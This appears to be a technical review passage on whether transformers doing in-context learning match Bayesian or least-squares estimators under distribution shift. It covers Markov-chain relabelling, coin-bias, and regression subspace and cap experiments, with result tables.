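For the first two tests, Feder and Urbanke used a transformer trained on an easier source. Each of the source's 64 tokens stands for a pair of symbols, one from each of two eight-symbol alphabets. This code is the same in every sequence, so the model can learn it during training. A setting called depth controls the chains' transition rows, which are uniformly random at depth 1 and concentrate on fewer symbols at greater depths.

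In the relabelling test, the researchers randomly permuted the 64 token labels and kept the permutation fixed throughout each sequence. The Bayesian reference still reads every label with the old code, under which the two symbols no longer follow independent chains. It can only fit the best pair of independent chains, so its regret does not go to zero however long the sequence is. Instead it approaches

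H(U′ | U) + H(V′ | V) − H(U′, V′ | U, V)

where U and V are the current symbols under the old code, U′ and V′ are the next ones, and H is the remaining uncertainty in bits. The formula gives the information that two separate chains cannot use. At depth 4 it comes to 2.237 bits, calculated from the test sources without running the transformer.

In the other test, one or both chains switched to a new transition matrix after 256 tokens. Neither the transformer nor the Bayesian reference received any signal of the change. The table shows the regrets, in bits, at depth 4 after 1,024 tokens.

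| Test source | Bayesian reference | Two-layer transformer |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.062 | 0.066 |
| Relabelled tokens | 2.299 | 2.309 |
| One new matrix | 0.236 | 0.239 |
| Two new matrices | 0.417 | 0.416 |

The reference's forecast is the product of its forecasts for the two chains, so its KL divergence from the truth is the sum of the two chains' divergences. Two new matrices should therefore add twice as much regret as one. Two new matrices added 0.350 bits to the transformer's regret, and doubling the increase from one gives 0.345 bits. Feder and Urbanke point out that any predictor that treats the two chains separately and alike would show this doubling. The agreement between the table's two columns is better evidence that the transformer follows the Bayesian reference in particular.

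### Why shared mistakes are strong evidence

Good estimators nearly agree on long prompts from the training family, but rival methods usually give different answers when the reference is wrong. In the test with two new matrices, the reference keeps using 256 tokens of outdated evidence. If it had restarted at the change, it would have had 768 relevant tokens and, judging by its performance on unchanged sources, a regret below 0.1 bits. The transformer's regret was 0.416 bits, so it apparently didn't discard the old evidence when the source changed.

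The size of an error alone can still mislead. In the relabelling test at depth 1, the reference has a regret of 1.039 bits and the transformer 1.040, but guessing uniformly among the 64 tokens would have a long-run regret of about 1.045 bits. The test therefore hardly distinguishes the reference from guessing at this depth. At depth 4, guessing would have a regret of about 2.89 bits, well above those of the reference and the transformer.

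Feder and Urbanke also compared the forecasts directly. After 1,024 tokens, the average KL divergence from the reference to the two-layer transformer was below 0.005 bits in every condition, so the average total variation distance was at most about 0.04. This comparison is much stronger evidence that the transformer and the reference made the same mistakes.

The match was less close on shorter prompts. After 32 relabelled tokens at depth 4, the two-layer model's regret was 0.209 bits above the reference's. In two runs with four-layer models, the gap was about 0.06 bits.

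### First appearances and copying

Feder and Urbanke's other two tests use data from the training family but evaluate particular kinds of prediction. In their shared-base source, all 64 transition rows come from one base distribution that favours some tokens. At depth 0 every row equals that distribution, and at greater depths each row has its own random deviation from it.

When a token appears for the first time, the prompt contains no earlier example of what follows it, so Laplace-smoothed bigram counting would give a uniform forecast. The Bayesian reference instead uses transitions out of other tokens to estimate the preferences that tokens share. At depth 1 after 64 tokens, the reference's forecast saves 0.799 bits over a uniform one, and an eight-layer transformer's saved 0.793. Both eight-layer runs stayed within 0.015 bits of the reference at every depth and prompt length tested.

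Single-token counting can also exploit shared preferences, so the researchers included it for comparison. At depth 8 after 64 tokens, it lost 0.21 bits compared with the reference, while the transformers lost about 0.01. The researchers also trained a transformer on a source whose rows share no preferences. A uniform forecast is optimal for a new token from that source, and the transformer lost at most about 0.0005 bits compared with that forecast. Transformers trained on the two kinds of source therefore learned opposite responses to an unseen context, each correct for the kind of source used in training.

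The copying test is meant to show when it helps to raise the probability of a token because it followed the current token earlier. Feder and Urbanke trained one four-layer transformer on ordinary sequences and another on shuffled versions, from which it could learn token frequencies but not which tokens tend to follow which. They tested both on ordinary sequences and took the difference in loss as the value of token order. For the reference value, they compared the full Bayesian predictor with one that uses only token frequencies.

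| Depth | Tokens seen | Bayesian gain (bits) | Transformer gain, two runs (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | −0.031 | −0.067, −0.061 |
| 2 | 32 | 0.062 | 0.055, 0.057 |
| 3 | 32 | 0.183 | 0.184, 0.181 |

At depths 2 and 3, the gains agree within sampling error. At depth 0, the order contains no information, so using it only adds errors. The transformers' loss there has the predicted sign but is twice the predicted size. They copied when copying was useful, but were worse than the reference at avoiding it when it was not.

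### Where the same networks depart from Bayes

Feder and Urbanke's coin experiments include a clear failure on data unlike the training data. Feder and Urbanke gave the same new sequences to two models, one trained on biases of 0.2 and 0.8 and the other on all biases.

On coins with a bias of 0.4, the Bayesian reference for the two-bias family converges to 0.2, the nearer of the two biases it allows. Its regret after 256 tosses was 0.151 bits, compared with 0.130 for the transformer. The gap was larger when the bias switched from 0.2 to 0.8 after 128 tosses. The reference needs about 128 more tosses to switch to 0.8, and at one point during this period the transformer's regret was 0.174 bits lower. The transformer's lower regret is evidence against a match.

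The transformer trained on all biases stayed within 0.009 bits of its own reference throughout the same tests. The two networks had the same architecture and the same amount of training, so neither explains the difference. A more likely cause is the range of head counts in each network's training data. With a bias of 0.2, 256 tosses give about 51 heads on average, and the 102 heads expected from a bias of 0.4 are eight standard deviations higher. Such a count almost never appeared in the two-bias model's training data. It was much more common in the other network's data, because every number of heads is equally likely when every bias is.

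This fits Feder and Urbanke's account, in which attention collects counts and the feed-forward network learns to turn them into a forecast, but only for counts that occur in training. It may also explain why the relabelling test succeeded, since relabelling changes how the two symbols depend on each other, but the counts for each symbol separately still look like those of an ordinary chain.

### Least squares as a failed prediction

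In linear regression, a transformer that closely matches least squares can stop doing so when the inputs or regression weights differ from those in training. In *Transformers Don’t In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025) trained 12-layer models on noiseless problems with 20 input dimensions and 40 examples. All the training inputs lay in a randomly chosen 10-dimensional subspace. They tested the models on inputs from that subspace, from the 10 dimensions orthogonal to it, and from the whole space.

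Least squares finds the true function in all three cases given enough examples. The transformer predicted well in the training subspace and badly in the other two cases, and its error grew steadily as the researchers moved an input out of the subspace. Its errors also differed from those of least squares restricted to the training subspace, so it wasn't simply ignoring the unfamiliar dimensions. Training two or three times as long made no appreciable difference.

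The researchers obtained nearly the same result when they restricted the weights instead of the inputs. In this version, however, the Bayes-optimal predictor for the training tasks would also fail on weights outside the training subspace, because its prior is confined to that subspace. The transformer's implied weight vectors were about nine times as long inside the training subspace as outside, which is consistent with Bayesian prediction. The failure therefore rules out least squares as a general description of the model, but not Bayesian prediction with the training prior.

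With very little noise, the Bayesian predictor would fit the outputs using only the 10 familiar dimensions. If the true weights lie entirely in the other 10, the outputs are unrelated to the familiar ones, and the predictor's expected error with 40 examples is 1 + 10/29, or about 1.34, times that of always predicting zero. A transformer error close to this figure would be much better evidence for the Bayesian account than the fact that the transformer and the Bayesian predictor both fail.

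When training inputs are restricted to a subspace, the training data do not determine a unique Bayesian prediction. A prior over all 20 weights and a prior that sets the weights outside the subspace to zero produce the same training prompts. They lead to different predictions for inputs outside the subspace, and the transformer's errors fit neither prediction.

Hill and colleagues also multiplied all inputs by factors from 0.5 to 10. This doesn't change the prior over weights, so least squares is still the Bayes-optimal method, and its error stays at zero. The transformer's error rose quickly as the scale moved away from the training scale, which counts against both descriptions. Training on inputs at scales 1, 2 and 3 greatly reduced this error.

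### Generalising to new directions

In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) found that transformers can succeed on weights outside the training range if that range is wide enough. They used 10 input dimensions, 50 examples and weight vectors of length 1, which lie on the surface of a sphere. During training, they drew weights only from a cap around one fixed direction, and they varied the cap's angle from 15° to 180°, the whole sphere.

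Models trained on caps narrower than about 120° did well only on weights within the cap. Models trained on wider caps had low and nearly equal error in every direction, including directions opposite the centre of the cap. With noisy outputs, the threshold rose to about 135°.

The untrained region is smaller than these angles suggest. In 10 dimensions, a 120° cap covers about 94% of the sphere, so the model had to generalise only to the remaining 6%. But the threshold was also about 120° in three dimensions, where the same cap covers 75%, so high coverage does not fully explain the threshold.

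The Bayes-optimal predictor for a 120° cap would predict poorly for test weights on the opposite side, because it assigns zero probability to weights outside the cap. The nearest weights inside the cap are 55° to 60° from the test weights, which gives a squared error of 0.85 to 1.0, where always predicting zero gives an error of 1. The transformer's error was close to zero, so its predictions were far from the Bayesian ones and close to those of least squares.

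### What could explain the different outcomes

On shifted data, a transformer can match one reference estimator but not another. The table compares the regression tests that have more examples than dimensions. "Exact" means zero error.

| Change at test | Least squares | Bayes-optimal for training | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise removed | Exact | Ridge, small error | Close to ridge |
| Weights outside the training subspace | Exact | Fails | Fails |
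| Weights opposite a 120° cap | Exact | Fails | Nearly exact |
| Inputs rescaled | Exact | Exact | Error grows |

The first row comes from another experiment by Hill and colleagues, who trained a transformer on noisy outputs and tested it on noiseless ones. The transformer did about as well as ridge regression and worse than least squares. Hill and colleagues present this as further evidence that it does not use least squares, but a Bayesian predictor that still includes noise in its model would do the same.

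No single reference accounts for all four rows, so the kind of shift must matter. In the two tests with new weights, training on a subspace leaves out some directions altogether, while training weights drawn from a cap vary in every direction. Goddard and colleagues suggest that Hill's models failed because their test tasks were at right angles to all the training tasks. Variation in every direction cannot be sufficient, since the weights in a 15° cap also vary this way and the model trained on them did not generalise. An experimenter could test whether the right angles or the missing variation caused the failure by giving the training weights a small spread in the missing dimensions and gradually increasing it.

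More varied training data helped in several of these experiments, but whether it improves a match depends on the reference estimator. A wider cap moved the transformer towards least squares and away from the Bayes-optimal predictor for its training tasks, whereas in the coin experiments a wider range of biases kept it close to the Bayesian reference. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* reports a threshold number of distinct training tasks, below which a transformer cannot solve new regression tasks and behaves like a Bayesian estimator whose prior covers only the training tasks. Goddard and colleagues trained 480 models with different cap angles and numbers of tasks, and found that good performance outside the cap required both a wide enough cap and enough tasks.

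Model size has a less consistent effect. In Feder and Urbanke's experiments, larger models came closer to the Bayesian reference, especially with a hidden code or a few dozen relabelled tokens. In Goddard and colleagues' experiments, models with 2, 3 and 10 layers all began to generalise at about the same cap angle. More layers may help a network compute a complicated prediction, but they cannot determine which rule it follows when several fit the training data.

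Transformers can also match reference estimators under shift on data other than token sequences. Garg and colleagues trained a transformer on random neural networks, and its errors on linear functions were close to those of its reference network. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) reports that Reuter and colleagues' transformers, trained to infer the hidden parameters of statistical models, often stayed close to Bayesian baselines on data from a different distribution.
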